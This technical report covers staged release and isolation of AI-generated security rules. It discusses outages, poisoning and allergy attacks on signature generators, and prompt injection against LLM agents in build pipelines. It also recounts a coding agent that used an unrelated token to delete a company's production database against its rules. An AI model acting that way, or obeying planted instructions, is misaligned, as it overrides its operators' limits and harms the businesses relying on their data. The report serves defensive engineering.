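# Isolation and staged release of AI-generated components in security-critical systems

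## Generated security components and the path to a live system

A security system protects computers by applying rules about which connections to accept, which logins to report and which web requests to refuse. Security engineers have traditionally written most of these rules by hand. Language models now write some of them, as do agents (programs in which a language model calls tools and acts on the results) and older automatic systems that don't use a language model. Any such program is a generator, and the rule, policy, configuration file or code it writes is a generated component.

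The live configuration is the set of rules and settings that a security system is currently applying to real traffic, users or machines. A mistake there takes effect at once and can shut out the people the system protects. Isolation and staged release are meant to keep a generator's mistakes out of the live configuration. The generator has no way to change that configuration, and its output is stored as a candidate, a component that has no effect yet. A candidate moves towards full live use one stage at a time. Each move is called a promotion, and each check the candidate must pass on the way is called a gate.

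### Detection rules, firewalls and access policies

A detection rule consists of a pattern and an instruction for what to do when something matches it. Intrusion detection systems apply such rules to network traffic or to activity on a single machine. *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (Radack, 2007), a bulletin of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines intrusion detection as monitoring events and analysing them for signs of possible security violations. An intrusion prevention system does the same and can also try to stop the incident. Many organisations also collect the logs of all their machines in one place and run detection rules over them using security information and event management (SIEM) software.

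A web application firewall stands in front of a website and applies rules to HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to request a page or submit a form. *Web Application Firewall*, an entry in a catalogue of defences by the US research organisation MITRE, contrasts it with an ordinary firewall, which acts as a gate between servers and does not filter the content of particular web applications.

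An access policy states which user or program may do what to which resource, rather than describing an attack pattern. For example, it may let the payroll program read the salary files but not change them. If the policy is too narrow, staff cannot work. An intruder who takes over one account under a policy that is too wide gets far more access than that account needed.

Detection rules can alert or block. An alert leaves a record and may notify an analyst, but the request still goes through, whereas a block stops it. The same pattern can be used for either, and Radack notes that administrators can usually switch prevention on or off for each type of alert. Some products choose by score. F5's *Violations*, the documentation of one web firewall, describes a default policy that only logs requests rated 1 to 3 and blocks those rated 4 or 5. In log-only mode, a rule runs on real traffic and records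 what it would have done, but blocks nothing. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, calls this count mode in its web firewall, while its *Amazon GuardDuty adds optional threat detection rules* (2026) describes a "dry-run mode" for trying out rules in a threat detection service.

### An example rule

Suppose that a generator writes this rule for a web application firewall:

```
if the request contains "../"
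then block it
```

In most operating systems, "../" means the parent of the current folder. MITRE's *CWE-22*, an entry in a public list of software weaknesses, gives an example of a path traversal attack that uses it. A website keeps each user's profile as a file in the folder `/users/cwe/profiles` and opens whichever file name the visitor supplies. A visitor who supplies `../../../etc/passwd` goes up three folders to the top of the file system, and from there reaches the server's password file. The request contains "../" three times, and the rule blocks it.

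Web designers use the same three characters, `../`, every day to point from one folder to a picture in another. In *How do people handle false positives on (e.g.) bootstrap css files?*, Hanselman (2021) told the mailing list of the OWASP Core Rule Set, a free collection of web firewall rules, that two path traversal rules were matching a stylesheet, the file that sets a page's appearance. The stylesheet came from Bootstrap, a common design toolkit, and contained `url(../images/corners.gif)`. If a customer uploaded that file through a website protected by the example rule, the rule would block it. This is a false positive, a harmless event that a rule treats as an attack.

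The rule also misses some attacks (false negatives). In 2021, version 2.4.49 of the Apache web server turned out to have a path traversal flaw, and the published exploits wrote the dot as `%2e`, which the server decoded back into a dot. A firewall that compares the raw characters finds no "../" in such a request. OWASP CRS (2021) announced that two of its rules, 930100 and 930110, detected the encoded form. Hanselman's stylesheet set off the same two rules ten weeks later, so better decoding had not fixed the false positives.

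A false negative leaves the website roughly where it would have been without the rule, whether the rule logs or blocks. The harm from a false positive depends heavily on the mode. While the rule only logs, the stylesheet takes up some of an analyst's attention, and the danger builds slowly. OWASP CRS's *False Positives and Tuning* warns that people start to ignore a system that raises too many false alarms. Once the rule blocks, the upload fails for every customer who tries it, and no analyst reviews the match first. OWASP CRS adds that this can create pressure to disable the rules or remove the firewall altogether, in which case one bad rule would lead the site to lose the protection of all the good ones.

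### What generators now write, and why

One way to reduce false positives is to narrow the rule. *RuleForge* (Garg, Hager and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that uses a language model to write web rules. One of its rules, which closely resembles the invented one, covers a flaw in an add-on for Jira, a project-tracking program. It matches a request only if the query part contains "../../" and the request goes to the one address where the flaw is. Stylesheets sent to other addresses no longer match, but the rule protects only one page of one product, and the next flaw needs its own rule.

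The National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public list of software flaws, added over 48,000 entries in 2025. Garg and colleagues report that the high-severity flaws alone numbered more than 15 times what an internal team could write rules for by hand. This ratio is based on one team's capacity and probably overstates the need for rules, because many flaws leave no recognisable trace in a web request. When the same researchers tried their system on ten flaws described in ordinary prose, the most common reason for rejecting a rule was that no web rule could have dealt with the threat. Still, a team that could write rules for less than a fifteenth of the high-severity flaws would probably miss some that matter.

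Delay matters as well as volume. *GRIDAI* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 days passed between the disclosure of the vulnerability behind WannaCry, the self-spreading ransomware of 2017, and the wide distribution of rules against it. The paper's research prototype uses several language-model agents to write rules for network intrusion detection systems. One agent first assesses whether a new attack sample is a variant of an attack that an existing rule covers. If so, another agent repairs that rule, which limits near-duplicates in the rule set.

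Generators also write rules for detecting attacks in logs. In *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (2026), one language model fills in a rule template from a threat report and a second criticises the draft. Elastic's *From plain English to production rule* presents a commercial version, in which an analyst describes an attack in plain English and an agent returns a rule. In its worked example, the analyst asks for a rule that matches three or more logins that failed because of bad credentials, followed by a failed second-factor check, a successful login and a change of privileges, in that order. The first rule was a valid query that would have run without an error message, but it counted failed logins whatever their cause and did not check the order of events. The analyst had to ask for both corrections. Elastic advises customers to review generated rules before enabling them.

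Access policies also reach live systems inside the cloud software that coding agents write. The checks that AWS recommends before such code reaches production include a ban on wildcard access policies, in which an asterisk stands for every action or every resource. The same agents can also write patches, which correct the vulnerable program itself. Email filters and ordinary firewalls use conditions and actions much like those of the "../" rule, so the same technique extends to them. An error in an email rule hides a message, while an error in a firewall setting can cut off a network.

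Security components were being generated automatically before language models. Li and colleagues review older methods that extract signatures automatically by searching for features common in malicious samples and rare in harmless ones. The Cloudflare outage of November 2025, one of the best-documented failures of a generated component, started with a file that an ordinary database query had produced.

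### The eight stages

The full path from generator to live system has eight stages, though few organisations use all of them and the names of the stages vary. The release process in the table is a program separate from the generator. Only it and a few engineers have the credentials to change the live configuration.

| Stage | What enters | What leaves | Who may write to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Generator | Vulnerability descriptions, attack samples, threat reports or an engineer's request | A generated component | Engineers who set its task; indirectly, anyone whose text it reads |
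| 2. Candidate store | The component, with a note of which generator wrote it and from what | A numbered, fixed version | The generator and human authors, who may add versions but not change old ones |
| 3. Automated tests | One version, with examples of attacks and of harmless events | A pass, or a failure report for the generator | Engineers, who maintain the tests; the test program, which records results |
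| 4. Approval | The version and its test results | A decision to approve, return or reject that exact version | Authorised reviewers |
| 5. Log-only mode | The approved version | A record of what it would have blocked | The release process |
| 6. Gradual release | The same version and a satisfactory record | The version at work on a small share of machines or traffic, then on larger shares | The release process |
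| 7. Full use | A version that did no harm on the smaller shares | Decisions on all traffic | The release process |
| 8. Rollback | An alarm or an engineer's order | An earlier version of the live configuration, back in force | The release process and engineers on call |

The generator can write only to the candidate store. It can fill that store with bad rules, which wastes the time of everyone downstream, but it cannot put a rule into force. The entry about "anyone whose text it reads" matters particularly for language models because they are vulnerable to prompt injection. If a generator works from public threat reports, an attacker can plant text in those reports that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions.

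The "../" rule might go through the stages as follows. The generator uses a description of a path traversal flaw to write the rule and sends it to the candidate store, where it affects no traffic. The rule fails testing because it misses a request containing `%2e%2e/`, and it is sent back. A second version decodes the request first and passes. The reviewer finds no problems and approves it. In log-only mode, the rule then flags many customers' stylesheet uploads, a case the tests didn't cover and the reviewer hadn't considered. The generator adds an exception for the upload page, which creates a new version, so the rule starts again from the candidate store. The new version passes log-only mode and blocks attacks on a small share of the machines, then on all of them. Months later the company opens a second upload page, customers complain that the rule blocks their uploads there, and the engineer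 on call orders a rollback.

Rollback can therefore follow any of the three earlier stages, and it is seldom the last thing that happens to a rule. It depends on someone having kept the last good version, which is the most recent configuration known to work. A machine that cannot load a new configuration can also keep using that version.

Some teams approve a rule only after running it in log-only mode, so the reviewer can judge it on real traffic. The argument for approving it first is that the machine must still load the rule and run it on every request in log-only mode, so a malformed or very slow rule can do harm even if it blocks nothing. Teams can address both concerns by approving the rule before the trial and deciding afterward whether to let it block requests. AWS tells customers to study the matches from count mode, write exceptions for the false positives, and only then move rules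 to blocking, one at a time.

### Continuous delivery and detection as code

Most of the path to a live system comes from ordinary software engineering. In continuous delivery, a term Jez Humble and David Farley popularised in a 2010 book, a team works in short cycles and keeps its software ready for release at all times. Programmers submit each change to a version control system, which keeps every earlier state of the code. A pipeline, a fixed sequence of automatic steps, then builds and tests the software, and a change that fails goes no further. Continuous deployment also removes the human decision to release, so any change that passes the tests goes live.

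Security teams later adopted the method under the name "detection as code". The security blogger Fortuna describes the practice it replaces, in which an analyst edits a rule in the SIEM console and the change goes live when saved, with no review, test or record of the earlier text. In his alternative, rules are files in version control, written in the vendor-neutral Sigma format, and a pipeline validates, translates, tests and deploys them. Every rule needs at least one test event that it must match and one that it must not match.

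A syntax check is not enough to validate the translation step. Sigma and the target system may use different names for the same log field, and if the pipeline applies the wrong mapping, the result is a valid query that matches nothing. The query produces no error message, and the lack of alerts looks the same as an absence of attacks. Fortuna also keeps each new rule in log-only mode, which he calls shadow mode, for at least seven days before a person decides whether to promote, adjust or drop it.

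Detection as code was designed on the assumption that people would write the rules. A person can write only so many in a week and usually knows something about the network they are for. At the most advanced level of *The Maturity Matrix* (infosecb), a scale for the use of AI in this work, agents draft, test and submit the rules, and people approve rules they did not write. The pipeline needs little change to support this. But many SIEM consoles still accept an edit as soon as it is saved, and a generator with a login to one can repeat analysts' bad habit of editing rules there directly, far faster than they can.

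## What can go wrong when the generator writes directly to a live system

On 18 November 2025 a generator sent a faulty file to every machine in Cloudflare's network, and much of the web traffic through the network failed for about three hours. Cloudflare is a US company whose machines pass pages from websites to their visitors and apply security rules. Cloudflare (2025) called the outage its worst since 2019. No attacker caused it. The generator was an ordinary database query, not a language model, and it wrote a new version of the file every five minutes.

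### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

The configuration file belonged to Bot Management, a product that scores each web request by how likely it is to come from an automated program. Customers use the scores in their own rules, for example to block probable bots. A machine learning model calculates each score from about 60 traits of the request, called features, and the file lists which features to use. The query wrote the file, which the model only read, and Cloudflare's distribution system quickly copied each new version to the whole network. The company wanted that speed because people who run malicious bots often change their tactics.

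The trouble started with a security improvement. The query ran on ClickHouse, database software that spreads one large table over many machines. Users query a combined table in a database named `default`, while the pieces that hold the data sit in a second database, `r0`. Until that day, a user who asked for a list of columns saw only those in `default`. At 11:05 (all times are UTC), engineers made users' access to `r0` explicit, as part of a project to apply limits and permissions to each user more precisely. The change worked as intended, and lists of columns now also included those in `r0`.

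The query that wrote the feature file asked for the name and type of every column in a table called `http_requests_features`. It did not specify a database, because until then the answer could only come from `default`. After the change it got the columns from `r0` as well. With three invented features, the difference looks like this:

```
before:  feature_a, feature_b, feature_c
after:   feature_a, feature_a, feature_b, feature_b, feature_c, feature_c
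```

The proxy, the program that handles each request, accepted at most 200 features. It reserved memory for them in advance to save time, and only about 60 were in use. The faulty file contained more than 200. It is not fully clear from Cloudflare's numbers how the file got that large, since twice 60 is only 120 and the company says only that the number of rows more than doubled.

When the proxy read the file, its limit check correctly returned an error. The code then called a function that halts the program on receiving an error, so visitors got an error page instead of the website. If the proxy had rejected the file and kept the last good version, it would have continued running with a slightly older list of features, and most visitors would have noticed nothing.

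Some customers were still on an older version of the proxy, which kept answering requests but failed to calculate the scores and gave every request a zero. Customers who blocked bots by score would then have blocked large numbers of real people. Those whose rules did not use the score noticed no effect. This failure was arguably harder to detect than a crash, since it produced no error pages.

Engineers were rolling out the permission change gradually, so at first only part of the database cluster had it. The query ran every five minutes and wrote a bad file if it ran on an updated part of the cluster, or a good one if it didn't. The network failed when a bad file arrived and recovered when a good one replaced it. Internal faults rarely behave like that, so the team suspected a large denial-of-service attack, which floods a network with traffic to make it unavailable. Cloudflare's status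 page, which runs on another company's machines, happened to go down at the same time, which made an attack seem more likely. Once the whole cluster had the new permissions, every file was bad and the network stayed down.

Gradual release therefore helped very little here, because Cloudflare applied it to the database change and not to the file that the database produced. It even made the diagnosis harder. The company's timeline shows how much of the outage went on finding the cause:

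| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | The first errors appear on customers' traffic |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects a problem, and a manual investigation starts a minute later |
| 13:05 | Engineers switch two affected services to an older version of the proxy, which reduces the harm |
| 13:37 | The team, now confident that the feature file is the trigger, works on restoring an earlier version |
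| 14:24 | Engineers stop the creation and distribution of new files and confirm that an old file works |
| 14:30 | The old file is in place across the network, and most traffic flows again |
| 17:06 | All services work normally |

Elsewhere in the same account, Cloudflare puts the start at 11:20. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), which relies on monitoring from outside the network, reports that services began failing at about 11:30. Whichever start time is used, the team took more than two hours to identify the file as the cause and less than an hour to replace it. They also had to stop the generator before restoring the old file, because its next run could have overwritten the good file with another bad one.

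The outage also affected the tools people needed to work around it. Most customers could not log in to Cloudflare's dashboard because the login page depended on a human-verification check that was also down. Cloudflare Access, which controls who may enter a company's internal applications, turned away most users who were not already logged in. Changes to its settings either failed or spread very slowly. After the feature file was fixed, a backlog of login attempts overloaded the dashboard for most of another hour. A security product that sits in the path of all traffic can easily cut off its own operators, which is a good reason to keep the rollback controls separate from it.

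Before the outage, the query's output took effect everywhere without anyone treating it as possibly wrong, a level of trust Cloudflare gave no outside user. The engineers who changed the permissions had probably never thought of the query as something that writes security components. Cloudflare has since promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks users' input.

### The CrowdStrike crash of July 2024

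Sixteen months earlier, a faulty update from the US security company CrowdStrike had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, by Microsoft's estimate. People wrote the rules in this update, not a generator, but the case is still relevant because CrowdStrike had several checks in place and the faulty rule passed them all.

CrowdStrike's Falcon product runs a program called a sensor on customers' computers. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can stop the whole machine. CrowdStrike sends new detection rules to the sensors as data files, which lets it respond to new attacks without changing the program. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes how one of these files caused the crash.

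In February 2024 the company added a new type of rule for detecting attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. Its definition listed 21 fields on which a rule could set a condition, but the sensor supplied only 20 values. This made no difference for five months, because every rule of the type accepted any value in the 21st field. On 19 July a new rule set a condition on that field. The sensor looked for the 21st value, read memory beyond the end of its list and crashed the computer.

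CrowdStrike's checks all missed the mismatch between the number of fields in the rule definition and the number of values the sensor supplied. The software that built the sensor did not compare the two numbers. The 12 automated test cases all had a wildcard in the 21st field, and a stress test used a rule that matched everything, so none of these tests needed the missing value. A program called the Content Validator passed the new rule because it compared the rule with the definition, which wrongly listed 21 values. CrowdStrike did not run each new rule in the real sensor software before release, and the sensor had no check to stop it from reading past the end of the list. The company then sent the file out without a staged release, a step it added afterwards. Ten days later, about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online.

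The validator is the most instructive of these for anyone who tests generated rules. It used the same mistaken definition as the rule's authors, so it could not catch their mistake. The same thing can easily happen if a language model writes both a rule and its tests, since a misunderstanding about the format will probably appear in both. Loading the rule into the real program on one spare machine would have shown whether it worked, regardless of who wrote it.

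The earlier successes were also misleading, because several rules of the new type had gone live without trouble before 19 July and a team could reasonably have concluded that the type was safe. A generator makes this problem worse by producing many more files. One that writes a file every five minutes produces 288 a day, but a long run of good files is little evidence that the first one to use a new field or exceed a limit the others stayed within will work.

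### Allergy attacks

Neither company was under attack that day, but an attacker who understands how a generator chooses its rules can cause similar failures on purpose. Researchers demonstrated this long before language models wrote any rules.

In the early 2000s, worms (programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next) spread faster than people could respond, so researchers built automatic signature generators. A signature is a detection rule that matches a feature of an attack, often a run of bytes. The generator monitors a network, sets aside suspicious traffic, searches it for common features, and sends the resulting signatures to a filter at the edge of the network. To be fast enough, it has to do this without waiting for a person.

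Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, showed how an attacker could make such a system block legitimate users. In an allergy attack, the attacker gives the generator material that leads it to write a signature matching those users' traffic. The attacker doesn't need access to the filter, because the generator already has it. The effect can also outlast an ordinary denial-of-service attack, since the traffic stays blocked until someone finds and removes every bad signature.

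The researchers tested one generator, Autograph, by feeding it traffic they had recorded on two of their own machines. They tried to make it block requests for three pages on their university department's website. Autograph has a list of byte sequences that it must never use as signatures, and the researchers made the task harder by filling this list with material from the three requests and from requests for five related pages. At every workable combination of settings, at least eight out of ten rounds produced harmful signatures. Many of those signatures would have blocked every web request from Internet Explorer.

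This was an offline test on a system that was already fairly old. It left out the worms and scans that a real network would also have recorded, which might have diluted the attacker's material. Chung and Mok expected that an attacker with a few more machines could overcome this dilution, but they did not try it. They had only published descriptions of eight other generators. They outlined attacks on several of these and judged one, Vigilante, not to be vulnerable.

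Vigilante runs on the computer under attack and detects when an intruder's data takes control of a program. It then replays the attack in an isolated copy to find which properties of the input made it succeed. The signature contains only those properties, so a request matches only if it would also take over the program. Autograph instead looks for bytes that suspicious messages share, regardless of what those bytes do. Chung and Mok regard this as the root of the weakness, and they name two things that make it easier to exploit. A loose test for what counts as suspicious lets an attacker submit material with little effort. And if the signature is based on different features from the ones that aroused suspicion, it may block traffic that does not look suspicious at all.

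Other researchers had proposed human review of every signature as one defence. Chung and Mok dismissed it because it would give up the speed that justified the generator, and because administrators who had to check each signature would switch the system off. Their objection is strong for a worm that spreads within minutes, but weaker for many of the rules that language models write now, where the alternative is often a wait of days or no rule at all.

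Chung and Mok (2007) argue in *Advanced Allergy Attacks* that comparing each new signature with a large body of recorded normal traffic, and rejecting any that match, does not solve the problem. A recording contains only past traffic, and legitimate traffic changes as websites publish new pages and add functions. A signature that matches nothing in the recording may therefore block real users later. From their analysis and from experiments with two other generators, Polygraph and Hamsa, they estimated that such attacks would block between 10% and 100% of requests to CNN, Amazon and Google, depending on the site and the attack.

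The wide range makes the figures hard to use as a forecast, and the exact numbers reflect websites in 2007, but the reasoning does not depend on them. Testing on recorded harmless traffic still catches careless rules like the one that blocked stylesheets, because customers' requests for stylesheets are already in the recording. It protects much less against an attacker who can guess what future traffic will look like. Log-only mode has the same limit, because a trial that ends on Friday cannot show how a rule would affect a page that goes online on Monday.

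### Polluted input that produces useless rules

An attacker may want to keep the generator from writing any useful rule. The worm then spreads freely, and the network's owners may believe they are protected. Two groups demonstrated this kind of attack against Polygraph in 2006.

Polygraph generates signatures for worms that change their appearance with every copy. It compares a pool of suspicious messages with a pool of harmless ones and looks for the parts that the worm cannot change. Some harmless messages always end up in the suspicious pool by mistake, and Polygraph's designers reported that it still worked when these made up to 80% of the pool. In *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006) studied what would happen if an attacker deliberately put misleading messages in the suspicious pool. Polygraph was not publicly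 available, so they built their own version from the published description.

Polygraph can generate three types of signature. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if each type either missed the worm or blocked more than 1% of harmless requests. With one decoy message for every real copy of the worm, so that decoys made up 50% of the pool, the attack succeeded in 44.4% of runs in one group of tests and 20% in another. With two decoys per copy, the success rates rose to 62.2% and 85%, respectively. The researchers write that 50% was enough to defeat Polygraph in a majority of cases, but their results do not support this for all three signature types together. Even so, material designed by an attacker did far more damage than the same amount of random error.

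A signature can become useless without being obviously broken. One type adds up points for each suspicious feature in a message and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. In one test, the highest threshold that still caught every copy of the worm also blocked 11.74% of harmless requests, and any higher threshold missed every copy, so no setting was acceptable. An engineer who raised the threshold to stop complaints about blocked requests would have ended up with a signature that never caught the worm.

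Perdisci and colleagues concluded that generators of this kind need a more reliable way to decide what goes into the suspicious pool. Newsome, Karp and Song, who had designed Polygraph, showed in *Paragraph* that even this would not be enough. Even if every message in the pool is a copy of the worm, the attacker writes those copies and can give them features that have nothing to do with how the worm works. If the generator's signature depends on such a feature, later copies can evade it by leaving the feature out. According to their analysis, a worm that Polygraph could otherwise stop after it infected 0.5% of vulnerable machines could reach 33% of them before an effective signature existed.

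That figure assumes the generator keeps all its earlier samples and learns from the full set each time. A generator that used only the latest batch would do worse, and Newsome and colleagues warn that an attacker could keep it from ever learning a correct rule. As defenses, they suggest algorithms that tolerate hostile samples, samples from sources the attacker does not control, and closer analysis of what each feature does in the attack, which Vigilante already used. *Hamsa*, published the same year, was described in its title as provably resistant to attack, but Newsome and colleagues argued that their attacks applied to it too. *LISABETH*, which introduced a later generator, describes another attack on Hamsa and claims better resistance for its own generator, based on tests with synthetic worms.

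### How far this applies to language models

None of the generators in these experiments was a language model, so their success rates do not show how often a false threat report would lead a language model to write a harmful rule. It is easier to judge whether the same kinds of attack are possible against a language model, because that depends on who controls the input and what the generator does with it.

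Attackers have at least as much control over the input as in 2006. Anyone can publish a threat report or exploit code. Logs come from the organisation's own machines but contain text that outsiders chose, such as the user name someone typed into a login page or the address a browser requested. A generator that learns about attacks has to read material from attackers, and choosing sources carefully cannot fully prevent that.

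The weakness that Chung and Mok identify as the root of the problem applies only partly to language models. Unlike Autograph, a language model can connect a rule with the flaw it is meant to cover, as Amazon's system did for the Jira add-on. But it usually relies on someone's description of the attack, whereas Vigilante had observed the attack succeed. If the description is false but plausible, the model may write a sensible rule for an attack that does not exist. A team can recover some of Vigilante's protection by running the exploit against a copy of the vulnerable program and checking that the rule matches. This test shows that the rule catches the attack, but not whether it also blocks legitimate traffic.

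Attackers may need to supply less false input than they used to. Autograph and Polygraph looked for features that many messages had in common, so an attacker had to supply a good number of them. A language model can write a rule from a single report, which is one of its main attractions but probably also means that one well-written false report could be enough to produce a bad rule.

False information and prompt injection call for different defences. Suppose a report lists the address of a company's payment provider among the addresses that criminals use. A filter that searches for hidden commands will find nothing wrong, because the report contains no instructions, and a generator that trusts the list will write a rule that blocks payments. With prompt injection, the attacker might tell the model to leave a certain address out of every rule. Comparing the list with other sources might expose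 the false address, but it would not reveal why a rule had an exception.

Generators that repair existing rules, such as the GRIDAI prototype, are riskier because they can damage rules that already work. This may happen if an attacker passes off a bad sample as a variant of a known attack. The candidate store limits this harm as long as the agent cannot overwrite earlier versions.

The largest difference is what a successful attack can reach. Autograph could only produce signatures, whatever input an attacker sent it. An agent can use any tool that its operators have connected, and if one of those tools edits the live configuration, a prompt injection can switch off a rule or approve a change. An agent with too much access can also do serious damage without an attacker, as happened when one deleted a production database at the software company PocketOS.

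Agents in build pipelines have already given outsiders this kind of opening. These agents sort bug reports or review proposed changes, often with credentials that let them alter the project. In December 2025 the security company Aikido reported that text from strangers could steer them in several projects, including Google's repository for its Gemini command-line tool, where Google fixed the flaw. In February 2026 the researcher Adnan Khan disclosed a similar weakness in Cline, an open-source coding assistant. An attacker could steer the agent that read the project's public bug reports, and through it reach the credentials for publishing new versions. Eight days later someone used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, which installed another program on developers' machines. People downloaded that version roughly 4,000 times in the eight hours or so it was available.

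These cases involved software packages, not detection rules, so they do not show how well rule generators would resist similar attacks. They are still worrying because, in both, a model read text from the public while holding access that somebody could use to change what other people run. A security team creates much the same setup when it connects a model to public threat reports and gives it a login to the firewall. A direct experiment on such a team's generator would need to measure how often a poisoned report produces the rule the attacker wanted and, separately, how often that rule gets through the gates.

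### Four kinds of failure

The failures fall into four kinds, and each has a stage on the path to a live system that is best placed to catch it:

| Kind | What happens | Example | Stage that should catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed | The security program cannot load or run the component | Cloudflare's feature file | Automated tests (stage 3) |
| Too broad | The component blocks harmless events | The "../" rule and the stylesheet | Automated tests (stage 3), then log-only mode (stage 5) |
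| Too narrow | The component misses attacks that it should stop | The "../" rule and the encoded dot | Automated tests (stage 3) |
| Maliciously steered | The component does what an attacker wanted | Autograph's harmful signatures | Approval (stage 4), or rollback (stage 8) if the harm appears later |

A malformed component is the easiest kind to catch, provided that the test loads it into the same program that runs on the live machines, with the same limits. A check on the format alone can miss the fault, as CrowdStrike's validator did. Log-only mode cannot replace the test. Cloudflare's proxy, for example, would have crashed on the oversized file even if it had been logging requests without blocking any. If a faulty component passes the test, gradual release should confine the crash to a few machines.

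Tests and log-only mode can expose an overly broad component only if the component itself is at fault. On Cloudflare's older proxy, customers' rules had not changed, but they began to block people because every score had dropped to zero. A rule that passed its trial months earlier can fail in this way whenever another generator changes the data it uses, so recording what it blocks remains useful after full release.

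A component that is too narrow causes the least immediate trouble and may survive the longest. Log-only mode rarely reveals the problem, because an absence of matches may only mean that no attacks occurred. The attack samples in the tests should include variants the generator has never seen. Otherwise, a signature that depends on an irrelevant feature of the samples will match all of them and pass. The harm is greater if the new rule replaces an older one that worked, or if the team delays fixing the vulnerable program because they believe the rule protects it.

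Malicious steering is a cause of failure rather than a form of it, so a steered component may also be too broad or too narrow. It has a separate row because the attacker may know the tests and design the input to get past them. A reviewer who checks the component's origin in the candidate store is more likely to catch it. For example, the reviewer might see that the only evidence for a rule blocking a payment provider is an anonymous post from the day before. Chung and Mok's later attacks could defeat even a careful reviewer, because the traffic that the rule will block does not exist yet. The first sign of trouble then comes from users who cannot get through, and the remedy is to withdraw the rule and stop the generator from writing it again from the same source.

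## Keeping the generator away from live systems

As long as the generator has no credential for the live configuration, a faulty or compromised generator can corrupt a candidate or leak any data it can read, but it cannot install anything.

Restricting an agent's credentials takes more work than giving it a full login and telling it in the prompt to leave production alone, but it protects production more reliably. A language model receives that instruction as text, alongside the task, the files it opens and anything an attacker has planted in them, and all of this text affects what it does next. The instruction therefore only makes a forbidden action less likely, whereas the server refuses any request whose credential lacks the required permission, whatever text led to it. A read-only credential also blocks every kind of change, including those nobody thought to forbid in the prompt.

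### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. Cursor, a commercial coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, which was hosted by the cloud company Railway. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page gives the date as 24 April 2026. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote before he knew whether Railway could recover the data.

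According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a credential that did not match. It searched for another and found a Railway token in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to delete the volume (Railway's name for a storage disk) that held the production data. The deletion took one request and nine seconds, with no confirmation step. Crane believed the backups had gone too, because they were on the same volume, and the newest copy he could restore was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

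The agent had instructions meant to prevent this kind of action. The one quoted in Crane's post was never to run destructive git commands unless the user asked for them (git is a version control program). A request to Railway is not a git command, so the rule did not literally cover what happened, though most engineers would have understood its purpose. When Crane asked for an explanation, the model answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That answer is weak evidence about the cause because it is newly generated text, not a record of what led to the action. It does show that the model could recite its rules after breaking them. Crane concluded that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing".

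Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Railway's API handled the request as it would one from a deployment script. Railway delayed deletions ordered through its dashboard by 48 hours but ran those sent to the API immediately.

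Crane writes that every Railway token effectively has unlimited power. Abdelwahab replies that the token involved had the broadest access available, and that Railway also offered tokens limited to a workspace, a project or a single environment. He concedes that Railway's page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging should have prevented the deletion. But the limits he describes for ordinary tokens restrict where a token works rather than what it can do, so Crane may not have been able to get the token he wanted, which would have worked only for domain settings.

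They also differ on the backups. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made them look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Railway did recover the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), which reproduces Crane's announcement of 27 April, describes the recovery as apparently complete. The customer, whose clients hand over cars every morning, still went about three days without knowing whether the data existed.

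Crane is the only source for the staging task, the token's purpose, the prompt's instructions and the nine-second figure, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Railway confirms the facts that matter most for separation: an agent found a token, the token had far more power than the work required, and the agent needed only one request.

Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions through its API, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. It also steers agents towards a connection that uses short-lived tokens, leaves none on disk and lets the customer choose which projects the agent can reach. An agent can still misuse a tool it is allowed to call, so Abdelwahab's claim that the connection's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

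The delay is a form of rollback, so it doesn't stop an agent with the same token from ordering the same deletion. It is a reasonable safeguard for a database, because undoing a deletion within 48 hours restores nearly everything. It would help less with a firewall, because an engineer can restore a deleted rule in seconds but can't undo the attacks that got through while it was missing.

### How GitHub Agentic Workflows separates writing from installing

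GitHub Agentic Workflows (2026) is built around this separation. It runs agents on software repositories, where they fix documentation, write tests or propose code changes. Teams that practise detection as code keep their rules in the same kind of repository, so a generated rule can go through the same process.

A team describes the task in a text file with some settings at the top. A compiler turns the file into a workflow for GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automatic jobs. In an ordinary Actions workflow, every program in a job runs on one virtual machine with the same privileges and can read the tokens stored there. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that this suits scripts that do the same thing every time. The same arrangement is dangerous with an agent, which may read a stranger's bug report and then do something nobody planned.

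GitHub's threat model assumes that the agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, communicate over unintended channels, and misuse permitted ones. GitHub's *Security Architecture* goes further and assumes that an attacker may completely control any untrusted container. It excludes attacks on hardware and cryptography, as well as side and covert channels, which leak information through effects such as timing.

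The design has three layers:

| Layer | What it controls | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Substrate | Memory, processes and network connections, through the virtual machine, its kernel, the container software and three trusted containers | A flaw in any of these, which may also undo the protection of the layers above |
| Configuration | Which components exist, how they connect and which tokens each one receives | A wrong or overly generous setting |
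| Planning | The order of the stages, the permissions of each stage and the data it may pass on | A badly drawn stage, or an error in enforcing the step from one stage to the next |

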